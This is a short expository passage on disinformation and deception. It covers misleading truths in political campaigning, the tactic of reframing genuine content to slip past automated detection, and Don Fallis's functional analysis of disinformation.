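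Misleading truths are common in politics too. Chadwick and Stanyer cite Boris Johnson, who repeatedly claimed during the 2019 British election campaign that the government would build 40 new hospitals, but left out that it had funding for only six. First Draft reports that people who spread disinformation have learned to reframe genuine content in misleading ways, because AI systems are less likely to detect it.

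In 2015, the philosopher Don Fallis proposed a functional analysis of disinformation, which Krstić later used as one of the models for his own account of deception. With this kind of analysis, a researcher can ask why someone keeps producing false stories, rather than what he believed when he wrote each one. The researcher still needs evidence about how the stories succeed. If a website earns money because readers believe its false stories, the stories' function may well be to mislead people. But if most readers share them as jokes, the site could earn just as much without misleading anyone.
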